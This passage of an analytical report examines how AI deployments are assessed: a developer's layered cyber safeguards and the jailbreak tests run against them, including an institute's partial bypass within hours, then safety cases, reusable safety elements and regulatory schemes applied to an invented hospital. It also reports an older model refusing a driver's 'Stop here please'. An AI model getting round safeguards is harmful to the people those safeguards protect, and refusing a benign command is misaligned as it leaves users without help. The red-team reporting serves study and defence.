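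Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead, and the app notifies the user. Developers who build on Fable get a refusal by default and have to switch on the substitute model. Similar safeguards cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic made the safeguards deliberately overcautious, and said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

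Mythos 5 was only in the first cyber tier and, in Anthropic's judgement, below CB-2. Anthropic therefore took more precautions in both April and June than its published levels required. That is to its credit, but it also means nobody could have predicted either decision from those levels.

The June decision rested on evidence that the safeguards would hold. In one internal test, an automated attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks). But the contestants and most of the outside testing firms worked on Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that this system was not identical to Fable. Anthropic also held a smaller private competition on Fable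 itself, which drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable's final safeguards and within hours found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Three days after the release, the US government overrode Anthropic's decision with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It was responding to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way to make Fable identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A company knows very little about millions of ordinary users, even if it can vet a few hundred organisations.

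Anthropic argued that the Amazon method had exposed nothing dangerous, because weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new safeguard that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would be based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

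### Which tests covered which version

Anthropic published one system card for both June models but did not run every test on both.

| Question | Version tested | How Anthropic applied the result to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How well can it carry out cyberattacks? | Mythos 5, without safeguards | Treated Fable as equal to Opus 4.8, because the safeguards would block Fable's own answers |
| Does it obey instructions hidden in documents? | Mythos 5 | Assumed Fable behaves the same way |
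| Does it show social bias? | Mythos 5, without product instructions | Assumed the extra safeguards make no difference |
| Does it refuse harmful requests? | Both | Tested Fable directly, with and without product instructions |

The first row matters most for security. Mythos 5 produced a working attack on a test version of Firefox's code in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable is as safe as Opus 4.8 on such tasks only while the safeguards work. In another hacking test, the safeguards intervened in 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

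Anthropic's reasoning in the second row is fairly strong, because the two versions share a model and Fable's safeguards mostly add a check. The reasoning is weaker when a safeguard switches the conversation to Opus 4.8, because the results for Opus then apply.

The most striking difference was between two ways of reaching the same model, Fable. Anthropic simulated long conversations with users at risk of suicide or self-harm and counted how often the model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable did so in 58% of conversations when testers reached it directly, as an outside developer would, and in 96% on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. The samples were small, with margins of error of 14 and 6 percentage points respectively, but the 38-point gap is far larger. The main reason for it was the standing instructions Anthropic had written for the website, partly to correct faults its reviewers had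 found.

A company that builds a counselling app on Fable doesn't automatically get those instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable ones, but the app's users would then be relying on instructions Anthropic had not tested. The website results may also go out of date. Anthropic calls them a snapshot from early June because it updates the instructions and safeguards on a different schedule from the model.

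### Medical advice, hiring and products for particular sectors

Usage policies allow customers to use the model for medical advice and hiring if they meet certain conditions. It would be useful to know how the model performs when customers meet those conditions, but the June system card contains little evidence about this.

Medicine is the better covered of the two. The card reports results on HealthBench, which has 5,000 realistic health conversations in 26 specialties, and on 525 conversations that physicians wrote about their own work. It also includes 135 simulated administrative tasks, such as appealing an insurer's refusal to pay. Anthropic gave the models no tools or custom instructions in the two conversation tests. These tests measure the quality of the models' answers, but not how many bad answers a reviewing doctor would catch, and the usage policy relies on that review to make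 medical advice acceptable.

The evidence on hiring is much thinner. The card's list of evaluations has no test in which the model ranks job applicants. The closest is a bias test that describes two people and asks a question about them. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. Mythos 5 was correct on 99.9% of these questions and on 84.5% of those where the description did contain the answer. Most of its mistakes were excessive caution, and it wrongly picked the stereotyped person in only 51 of nearly 30,000 cases. These results are reassuring about crude stereotypes, but a recruiter asks for a ranking, so the model can't answer that nobody can tell. A model could pass this test and still consistently rank applicants with a gap in their employment slightly lower, which would disadvantage many mothers.

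OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and Google sells Gemini for Government, but these names describe the customers, so a buyer still has to ask which tests the company ran on the product. OpenAI has had one usage policy for all its products since October 2025, so a hospital must have a human review high-stakes medical actions whichever version it buys.

Government customers can sometimes negotiate different rules. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. In both cases, the public may never see the terms.

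### Companies that write their own rules

An AI company writes its own tiers, decides where its products belong and can change the boundaries later, as companies have done many times. It also earns more if it finds a model safe enough to sell.

The most serious problem concerns the CB-2 level. In April 2026 it covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately funded team with expert support to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted then that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of this description, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said the description did not match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. By June the level required a model to replace scarce experts, and Mythos 5 did not meet it. The new wording is clearer and, by dropping the comparison with COVID-19,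 covers a wider range of weapons. Still, Anthropic is asking for a lot of trust by rewriting a threshold that its models arguably met.

Other changes have tightened some rules and loosened others. Anthropic once limited its conditions for high-risk uses to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who makes recommendations in those high-risk areas. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed how its safeguard against helping rival AI developers worked. A later version, Fable 5.1, allowed some searching for software flaws that Fable 5 had blocked. By November, Fable 5.2 sent flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to a newer model, Opus 5. A customer who relied on the June assessment would have to check each of these changes to know whether the assessment still applied.

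The safeguard against helping rivals also involves a conflict of interest. Anthropic justifies it as a way to avoid speeding up developers with weaker protections, but it protects Anthropic's business too.

Critics also complain that usage policies protect the company more than the public. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift liability to users. In October 2025 OpenAI prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional, but the law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that the tools would keep answering such questions as before. If they do, the rule changes who is to blame for bad advice but does little to protect the people who follow it.

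The companies reply that they have to change rules for a new technology as they learn more. Anthropic calls its usage policy "a living document", and OpenAI says that it updates its rules to protect people better and to avoid being too restrictive. Some updates change only the wording. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced simpler language with no new policies and no change in enforcement. Anthropic can also point out that it published the embarrassing material itself, including the problem with CB-2 and the 58% result, and that it let a government institute use the system card to report an unfinished attack on its safeguards.

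These are fair points, and outsiders would know much less without the companies' disclosures, but a company can stop disclosing at any time. Anthropic accepts that voluntary rules are not enough. After the export controls ended, it promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers of such models.

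## The case for assessing every deployment separately

Claude Fable 5 handled conversations with users at risk of suicide or self-harm much better on Anthropic's website than through direct access. Many safety engineers would expect this, because they regard safety as a property of a system in its setting. On this view, an assessment of the model alone cannot justify approving a use, because it leaves out too much of what makes that use safe or dangerous.

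The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a similar view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is phishing emails, which link to harmful websites. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it is given no information about the website. The only sure way to stop a model writing phishing emails would be to stop it writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as software that scans incoming email.

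Despite its broad title, the essay is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It accepts that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any setting. It also says that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong medical or legal advice. Most of a hospital's worries are of this kind, so the engineers' version of the argument, which deals mainly with accidents, is more relevant to hospitals.

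### The premises of the argument

The case for separate assessment has roughly four premises:

- Whether a system causes harm depends on its setting, including its users, its task and the checks around it.
- Settings differ enough to change the verdict.
- Someone who tests only the model cannot know what each setting is like.
- A verdict justifies a use only if it takes account of everything that decides whether the use is safe.

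A system's safety depends on its setting. This follows almost directly from the definition that engineers of critical systems use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) defines safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its environment, so nobody can judge safety without knowing something about that environment.

A delay of a few seconds does no harm when a model is drafting a letter, and a needless refusal from a chatbot is usually just annoying, but either could be dangerous in a moving car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four language models each received 30 spoken commands through open-source software that turns a driver's words into instructions for the vehicle. GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds from speech to instruction, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 43 metres. Gemini 3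 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused to help when the driver said "Stop here please". Thirty commands are too few to estimate failure rates, and newer models have since come out.

The claim that *every* deployment needs its own assessment depends on a less certain premise, that settings always differ enough to change the verdict. A car and a chatbot differ that much, but twenty hospital wards that use the same summary tool in the same way may not. The essay supports this premise with examples rather than measurements.

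A tester can state which settings the results cover, even without knowing every setting. A ladder, for example, is safe only on suitable ground, but its manufacturer can test the design once and tell buyers to stand it on a firm, level surface.

Help with weapons is an important exception to the demand that a safety verdict take account of everything, because one test of a model can set an upper limit on the help that any product built on it could give. In a related reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

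The argument therefore shows that model tests are rarely enough by themselves, but not that each deployment needs its own complete assessment.

### Upstream and downstream safety

John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, compared the two traditions in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* in January 2025. Downstream work starts from a situation in a particular place that could lead to harm, known as a hazard. The same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home and a factory. It must limit the force it uses on frail care home residents who may move unpredictably, while the people most at risk in a factory may be maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

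Engineers then work backwards from the hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it, a method called fault tree analysis. At the hypothetical hospital, the hazard might be that a patient receives a drug they are allergic to. This could happen if the model leaves the allergy out of the discharge summary, the physician misses the omission and the pharmacy's software gives no warning. The hospital therefore needs to know how often physicians miss such omissions and how often the software fails to warn, as well as the model's error rate.

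Upstream work starts from what a model can do and includes the tests that developers report in system cards. The York engineers observe that attempts to break a model's safeguards may succeed tens of per cent of the time, whereas traditional safety targets can be no more than one failure in a million operations. They add that nobody can tell whether the higher rate is acceptable without knowing the context of use.

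The engineers want the two traditions to share evidence. Upstream tests might show that a model does worse on unfamiliar material, and downstream analysts would ask what that means in their setting. For a self-driving car moving from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size. Analysts also have to look for shared causes of failure. If the hospital used a second model to check the first, and both were trained on the same data, both might miss the same allergy.

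### One safety case in four parts

Safety cases, in which engineers document their argument that a system is safe, began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries adopted them after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion and railways after the King's Cross fire.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that joins upstream and downstream evidence. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure has four linked parts, and at the hospital different organisations would hold the evidence for them.

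| Part | What it argues | Who would hold most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected | The hospital |
| System | The whole system, including human checks, keeps the hazards under control | The hospital |
| Purpose-specific model | A model built or adapted for one task meets that task's safety requirements | Whoever built or adapted it |
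| General-purpose model | The model's broad capabilities cannot cause unacceptable outcomes, or safeguards prevent them | The developer |

The developer could write much of the last part once for all its customers, but this shared text, like the FDA's proposed master file, would not authorize any use.

Habli and colleagues show how a clinical hazard can lead to a change in a model. Their example is an AI system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can be dangerous, and the original model recommended large changes 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same cases. After the engineers changed what the model learned from and penalised sudden dose changes during training, the figure fell to 8%.

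A hospital that rents access to a closed model cannot retrain it like this. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to organisations in this position, which have to build closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. According to the car study, they have little access to a model's technical details and no control over its training data, although safety engineers normally expect to trace a component's history from data collection to testing.

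This is also a problem for separate assessment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case must cover a system's whole life. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that an engine is safe. By that standard, the hospital could test its deployment thoroughly and still lack the part of the safety case that covers the model's development, because only the developer knows how it built the model.

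### Car parts made for an unknown car

The car industry has a compromise between reusing an assessment everywhere and starting again each time. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, a company normally begins with a function of a particular vehicle, such as braking. It identifies the hazards, grades them and derives safety requirements for each component. A chip maker that doesn't know which cars will contain its chip can't do this, so the standard lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context".

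Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, describe the process, which has four main steps:

1. The maker assumes a vehicle design and the safety requirements its part would have to meet.
2. It develops and tests the part against those assumptions.
3. It passes on the assumptions and evidence to the integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle.
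4. The integrator establishes whether the assumptions hold in that vehicle.

The package usually includes a safety manual, which explains how to integrate, configure and test the part, according to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026). *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption about use.

Suppose a sensor maker assumes in its safety evidence that the car will respond to an error signal within 50 milliseconds. If a carmaker's car takes 200 milliseconds, the evidence does not cover it, and the carmaker has to speed up the response, change the sensor or show by new analysis that the delay is safe. If the car responds in 40 milliseconds, the carmaker can rely on the evidence without repeating the sensor maker's tests.

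Šljivo and colleagues also separate promises that must hold in every intended use from promises that hold only in some. In one of their examples, the maker of software that positions a construction machine's lifting arm might promise for every intended use that the software rejects invalid settings, but promise a certain accuracy only on machines with particular physical properties. A language model's developer could similarly make a general promise about resisting hidden instructions and a narrower one about omissions in English discharge summaries.

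The method is difficult to apply. One of the York engineers advised on an electric motor that a car maker might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle, or in various combinations. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes an "inherent ambiguity" in dividing safety work between companies on the basis of assumptions. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, many component makers were highly critical of it at first, but most have since learned to work this way.

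### Stating where a system is meant to work

Developers of self-driving cars use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. A safety element's assumptions are mostly instructions to another company about what to build around a part, while an operational design domain is guidance for everyone on where the finished system should operate.

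*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the idea to AI in general. The description would cover the field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the protected groups affected, and assets such as data and computing power. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risks.

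Khlaaf asks for a risk assessment for each intended use, which is less demanding than requiring one for each deployment. Two hospitals that draft the same kind of summary might share much of an assessment. Khlaaf also compares the approach with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and don't approve a "generic" vehicle. The comparison supports considerable reuse of assessments, since airlines can fly many aircraft of one certified design.

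The system part of the BIG argument has to show that a system stays safe both within its operating context and outside it, because setting that boundary is useful only if the system also behaves sensibly when it is crossed. If the hospital's message assistant has been tested only on adults, it needs a way to detect that a child is writing and pass the conversation to a nurse.

### A list of assumptions for a language model

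For a language model, the list would include both assumptions about the surrounding system and limits on where people use the model. The hospital could easily check some of the entries.

| Assumption | Could the hospital check it? |
|---|---|
| The model, instructions and settings are the ones the developer tested | Partly. It can record the version name, but only the developer knows about hidden changes |
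| Documents are in the tested languages and of the tested types and lengths | Yes, by sampling its records |
| Users are trained staff | Yes, if they log in. For the public it knows much less |
| The agent can use only the listed tools and data | Yes, by inspecting permissions and trying forbidden actions |
| Answers arrive in time | Yes, if it measures the slowest answers as well as the average |
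| The system copes when the model refuses or fails | Yes, by causing refusals and failures on purpose |
| A physician reads each draft carefully | Partly. A signature does not prove it, but planted errors would show how many physicians catch |
| The hospital's cases resemble those in the developer's tests | Only if the developer describes its tests in enough detail |
| The model behaves in daily use as it did in the tests | Not fully. Monitoring can reveal differences but cannot rule them out |

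The entries about permissions, timing and documents work much like a car maker's. The last two entries are harder, and the hospital may be unable to settle them no matter how careful it is.

The list may also be incomplete. The maker of an electronic part usually knows from its design that heat or voltage could make it fail, but a language model's developer may not know which features of a setting matter. The car study cites research from 2023 in which further training on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects on a model's safety, and few people would have thought to list that data as a hazard. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends requiring the manufacturer to argue that its assumptions about how people will use the product are complete, and the supplier to do the same for its assumptions about how its component fits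 in. This would expose some gaps, but finding features nobody suspected also requires experiments that change the setting.

### Cost, scale and small deployers

The strongest practical objection to separate assessment is the money and time it takes. Companies rarely publish what a safety case costs, but some figures exist for time. Autonomous Vehicle International estimates that a company needs six months to a year to write the procedures and records that ISO 26262 requires, and another year of using them to show that its processes are stable. A company can spread that effort over many products, but each deployment still needs additional work.

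Suppose the invented hospital finds fifty uses for its model, and doctors check a hundred outputs for each at fifteen minutes apiece. One round takes 1,250 hours. If the hospital repeats the work four times a year because the vendor keeps updating the model, it needs about three doctors working on this full time. The evidence for each use could still be weak, because a use with no serious errors in its hundred outputs could have a true error rate of nearly 3%.

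McDermid, Jia and Habli acknowledge that safety work done largely by hand is "intractable at the scale of GPAI applications" (uses of general-purpose AI), and hope that software tools, perhaps including AI, can take over some of it. Regulators would struggle too. The engineers note that a maritime agency, for example, has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks beyond shipping.

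A dental practice with four employees would not carry out a separate safety assessment. If the rules required one, the practice would probably give up the tool, use it without telling anyone or copy a safety case from the internet. Safety engineers are familiar with the last problem. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan warned about safety cases turning into paperwork. They also report critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

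Supporters can reply that a safety case should be as detailed as the risk requires. A tool that sends appointment reminders might need one page, while one that advises patients about chest pain would need far more. If the developer shares its evidence, this is close to the car industry's compromise. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. FedRAMP tells agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate, whereas these engineers would presume that it does not apply until someone has checked its assumptions. The dental practice cannot measure an error rate of one in a thousand, but it can check simple assumptions, such as that its patients write in a language the developer tested and that a dentist reads every reply.

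## The same hospital assistant classified under all four schemes

This comparison applies all four classification schemes to the invented hospital, although no real hospital would face them all at once. It treats the hospital as American for the FDA's rules, European for the AI Act, and a veterans' hospital run by the US government for FedRAMP. The hospital's model comes from Anthropic, so it must also follow Anthropic's usage policy.

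The table gives the likely result for each use, assuming the hospital buys or builds a separate product for each. "Probably" means the result depends on details of the product, and "uncertain" means either result would be reasonable.

| Use | FDA | EU AI Act | Impact rating for a federal agency | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge summaries | Probably not a device | Uncertain | Probably high | Probably no special conditions |
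| Answering messages about symptoms | A device, but how strictly regulated is uncertain | Probably high-risk | Probably high | High-risk |
| Ranking job applicants | Not a device | High-risk | Probably moderate | High-risk |
| Booking appointments | Probably not a device | Probably not high-risk | Uncertain, moderate or high | Probably no review needed |

### Discharge summaries

FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains which software for health professionals the agency does not regulate as a device. It gives discharge papers as an example of a suitable output. The software must also meet other conditions. It must not analyse medical images, so it could summarise a radiologist's written findings but not the scan. The physician must also be able to review the basis for any recommendation, which is easier if the draft shows where in the patient's notes each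 statement came from.

The result is only probable because a language model may write more than its maker planned. If the draft recommends a particular antibiotic, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules as long as that antibiotic is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer position than the agency took in 2022. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, from another law firm, Crowell & Moring, is more cautious and advises companies to re-examine the status of documentation tools that also generate clinical content.

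Under the EU AI Act, the discharge-summary tool could fall in the high-risk tier or the lowest one. Annex III does not list drafting medical records, so the tool would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that an outside body must assess. Software that provides information for treatment decisions normally is such a device. A discharge summary informs the next doctor's decisions, but the maker could argue that its tool only condenses what the records already contain.

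Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summaries from its high-risk conditions, provided they are not the final recommendation that someone receives. But many hospitals give patients a copy of their discharge papers. If the copy includes a dose the model proposed, the patient is receiving medical advice, so a qualified person must review it and the patient must know that AI was involved. If the physician chose the dose and the model only explains it, the exemption still applies.

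### Replies to patients about their symptoms

The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device. The consequences are less clear, because the agency plans to apply its existing policies to such software, and it chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk functions. It might not enforce them for replies about a mild rash, but it probably would for replies about chest pain. It is also unclear who would have to apply for authorisation if the hospital built the tool itself, since Anthropic does not sell the model as a medical device.

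The replies are probably high-risk under the EU AI Act, for either of two reasons. Advice on whether someone's symptoms need treatment would probably make the tool a medical device that needs outside assessment. Annex III of the Act covers the triage of emergency patients, and telling some people to come in immediately and others to wait could count as triage.

Anthropic's policy is the most definite of the four. Interpreting a patient's symptoms for triage is a high-risk medical recommendation, so a qualified person must review each reply before the patient sees it. The hospital sends replies without review, which would break the policy. To comply, it would have to add a reviewer, such as a suitably trained nurse, or limit the assistant to general information not applied to the patient's own case.

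Adding a nurse could also change the FDA's classification, because the software would then be advising a professional and might no longer be a device if it met the agency's other conditions. But a tool meant for judging chest pain would remain a device even with the nurse, because the FDA assumes that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice in a critical, urgent decision.

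### Ranking applicants and booking appointments

Ranking job applicants is the use with the most definite classifications. It has no medical purpose, so the FDA does not regulate it. The EU treats it as high-risk, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply because the software profiles people. Anthropic also lists candidate ranking as a high-risk use, and requires a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. An experienced recruiter would qualify, but the hospital's IT manager probably would not.

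Anthropic's approach to hiring could also affect the other three uses in the EU. Anthropic permits ranking applicants, subject to conditions, rather than excluding that use. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant sold on those terms might count as intended for hiring. If it did, and the hospital used it for everything, even appointment bookings would run on a high-risk system.

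Most of the rules do not apply to the booking agent as long as it only does clerical work. Anthropic exempts a model that carries out a decision someone has already made, although the agent must disclose that it is AI if it writes to patients, and the hospital is responsible for its actions. But if two patients want the same slot and the agent gives it to the one whose message sounds more urgent, it is setting priority on a waiting list, which Anthropic treats as high-risk. The FDA might then regard the agent as software that analyses symptoms, and European regulators as a triage system.

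Splitting the work between two agents might not avoid this. If the symptom assistant judged the urgency and the booking agent acted on that judgment, the two could form one high-risk system under the Commission's draft.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for models that take physical actions on their own. Someone must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and its safety limits must work independently of the model. The booking agent operates a calendar rather than equipment, so it needs neither control, although wrongly cancelling an operation could hurt a patient as badly as a faulty machine could.

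### One security certificate for all four uses

The veterans' hospital would rate its system by the information it holds. Someone who deleted an allergy from a summary or altered a reply about chest pain could cause a death, so both kinds of information probably rate as high impact. Leaking or altering job applications could do serious harm but is unlikely to kill anyone. The rating for the appointment calendar depends on how quickly staff would notice a missing operation. If all four uses run in one system, the highest rating applies to everything, so the job applications get the same starting set of controls as the allergy records.

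FedRAMP certifies the cloud service separately, and a certificate for Anthropic's service would cover all four uses. To rank applicants or diagnose patients with the assistant, the hospital would normally also have to meet the White House budget office's requirements for high-impact AI.

### How the schemes compare

The schemes classify different things and produce different results. Anthropic's column combines its usage policy with its rules for releasing models and vetting users.

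| | FDA | EU AI Act | FedRAMP | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is classified | The product | The system | The cloud service | Uses, models and users |
| By which property | Intended use and risk | Intended purpose, mostly within listed fields | How much evidence the company supplies | The advice or decision, the model's dangerous capabilities, and the user's identity and purpose |
| Who decides | The FDA, on the maker's evidence | Usually the provider, whom authorities can overrule | The company picks a class and FedRAMP certifies it | Anthropic |
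| What is tested | Mainly the finished device | The system, against the Act's requirements | The service's security | Mainly the model and its safeguards |
| What a pass permits | Sale for the intended use | Sale across the EU for the stated purpose | Reuse of the evidence by agencies, which still authorise their own use | Use under the policy's conditions |
| What ends the permission | A change that needs new authorisation, or a recall | A substantial modification, a new purpose or action by the authorities | Loss of the certificate, or an agency's decision to stop | A breach of the policy, or new rules from Anthropic |

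Permission can also be flagged or limited before it ends. In July 2026 FedRAMP added an "In Remediation" status to its public listings and a clear sign that a company is following a corrective action plan. Anthropic can warn a customer or slow its access before cutting it off. If Anthropic ended the hospital's access, all four uses would stop at once, including any that had worked perfectly. None of the four schemes automatically withdraws permission when the error rate rises at one hospital.

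### The disagreement over human review

The FDA gives the most weight to human review. Its August discussion paper ranks software that acts under a clinician's supervision below software that acts alone, and its January guidance says that a professional's ability to review the advice can help keep software outside device regulation. Human involvement does not affect the class under the European Commission's draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. Anthropic falls between the two because it requires human review for high-risk uses but still classifies them as high-risk. FedRAMP's classes do not depend on whether anyone checks a model's answers.

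This disagreement arises partly because "risk" is used to mean different things. The FDA's grid is meant to judge how dangerous a function is in practice, taking supervision into account. The EU's tier determines which systems must have precautions, including human oversight, so it would be odd to exempt a system from that requirement because its provider had already arranged oversight.

The disagreement still affects how much evidence a hospital sees. In the earlier example, physicians caught nine out of ten serious errors, and one summary in 1,000 went out with a serious error. If overworked physicians at another hospital caught only half, one in 200 would, five times as many. Both hospitals could truthfully describe the tool as supervised. A scheme that gives credit for supervision without measuring it would be too lenient for the second hospital, and one that never gives credit may be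 too strict for the first.

It would make more sense to give credit for review that someone has measured, for example by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the physicians catch. The FDA's proposals would allow this because the agency may test the professional and the software as a team. The EU could consider the same results when it checks whether oversight is adequate, though they would not change the system's class.

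### The disagreement over reuse

FedRAMP expects agencies to rely on its evidence. *Agency Use* (2026), the May preview of its rules, states that an agency must not add security requirements to a certified service without a demonstrable need. The FDA's proposed master file would carry no such presumption of reliance.

Neither the FedRAMP certificate nor the master file is permission to use or sell a product. They differ mainly in who has to justify themselves. An agency needs a reason to ask for more than FedRAMP's evidence, while a device maker has to prove its case even when it can cite a master file.

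Each rule suits what it covers, because agencies share a cloud company's servers, while each device maker adds instructions and data that can change the advice a patient gets. The hospital would run into trouble if it extended FedRAMP's presumption from the servers to the advice.

### Categories that bring different uses together

The EU and Anthropic would probably put the replies about symptoms and the ranking of applicants in the same high-risk category. The FDA would regulate the replies as a device but ignore the ranking, because it has no authority over hiring. That does not show that the ranking is fair, just as placement in the EU's lowest tier does not show that a system is harmless.

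Discharge summaries and bookings are the two uses most likely to be grouped together as minor. Both probably fall outside the FDA's device rules and Anthropic's review requirement, and they may also fall outside the EU's high-risk tier. But a hospital that tests whether summaries omit allergies learns almost nothing about whether the booking agent cancels the wrong operation.

Whether the hospital can share evidence depends on two factual questions: whether behaviour measured in one context carries over to another, and whether the contexts within a category are similar enough in risk for one verdict to cover them all. The answer can be yes to the first and no to the second. For example, a model might omit allergies equally often at two hospitals, but if only one has pharmacy software that warns about allergies, patients at the other face a much greater risk.

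## Whether behaviour measured in one setting carries over to another

Researchers can test whether a result carries over by measuring the same model again after changing one part of its context. In most of the experiments described here, failure rates changed a great deal. Some models refused a harmful request in chat but carried it out when they had tools, and models that could name an illness from a doctor's description were much less helpful to ordinary people. Comparisons were more consistent across settings, since the safer of two models in one setting was usually the safer one in another. Instructions that made one model more careful also tended to work on others.

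### One sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Predictive models had this problem before chatbots existed. Epic, which sells patient record software, supplied hospitals with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model with data from three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's warnings against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

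Such a model can be judged by how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure in Michigan was 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis, since Epic had relied on billing codes and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. But the tool and its purpose were the same everywhere, so a scheme based on intended use would put all these hospitals in one category, even though the earlier results poorly predicted how the tool would perform at the next hospital. A general-purpose model is trained on far more varied material and may perform better at a new hospital, but it also has more parts that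 hospitals can set up differently.

### A model by itself and a person using it

One of the largest drops in performance appeared when researchers added ordinary users. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers gave the scenarios to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used a model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Reuters reported the results in *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

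| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group. They scored 60 percentage points lower than the models alone at identifying conditions, and about 12 points lower at choosing the right action, which matters more for safety. The models alone were much worse at choosing the right action than at identifying conditions, which anyone who looked only at their medical knowledge would have missed.

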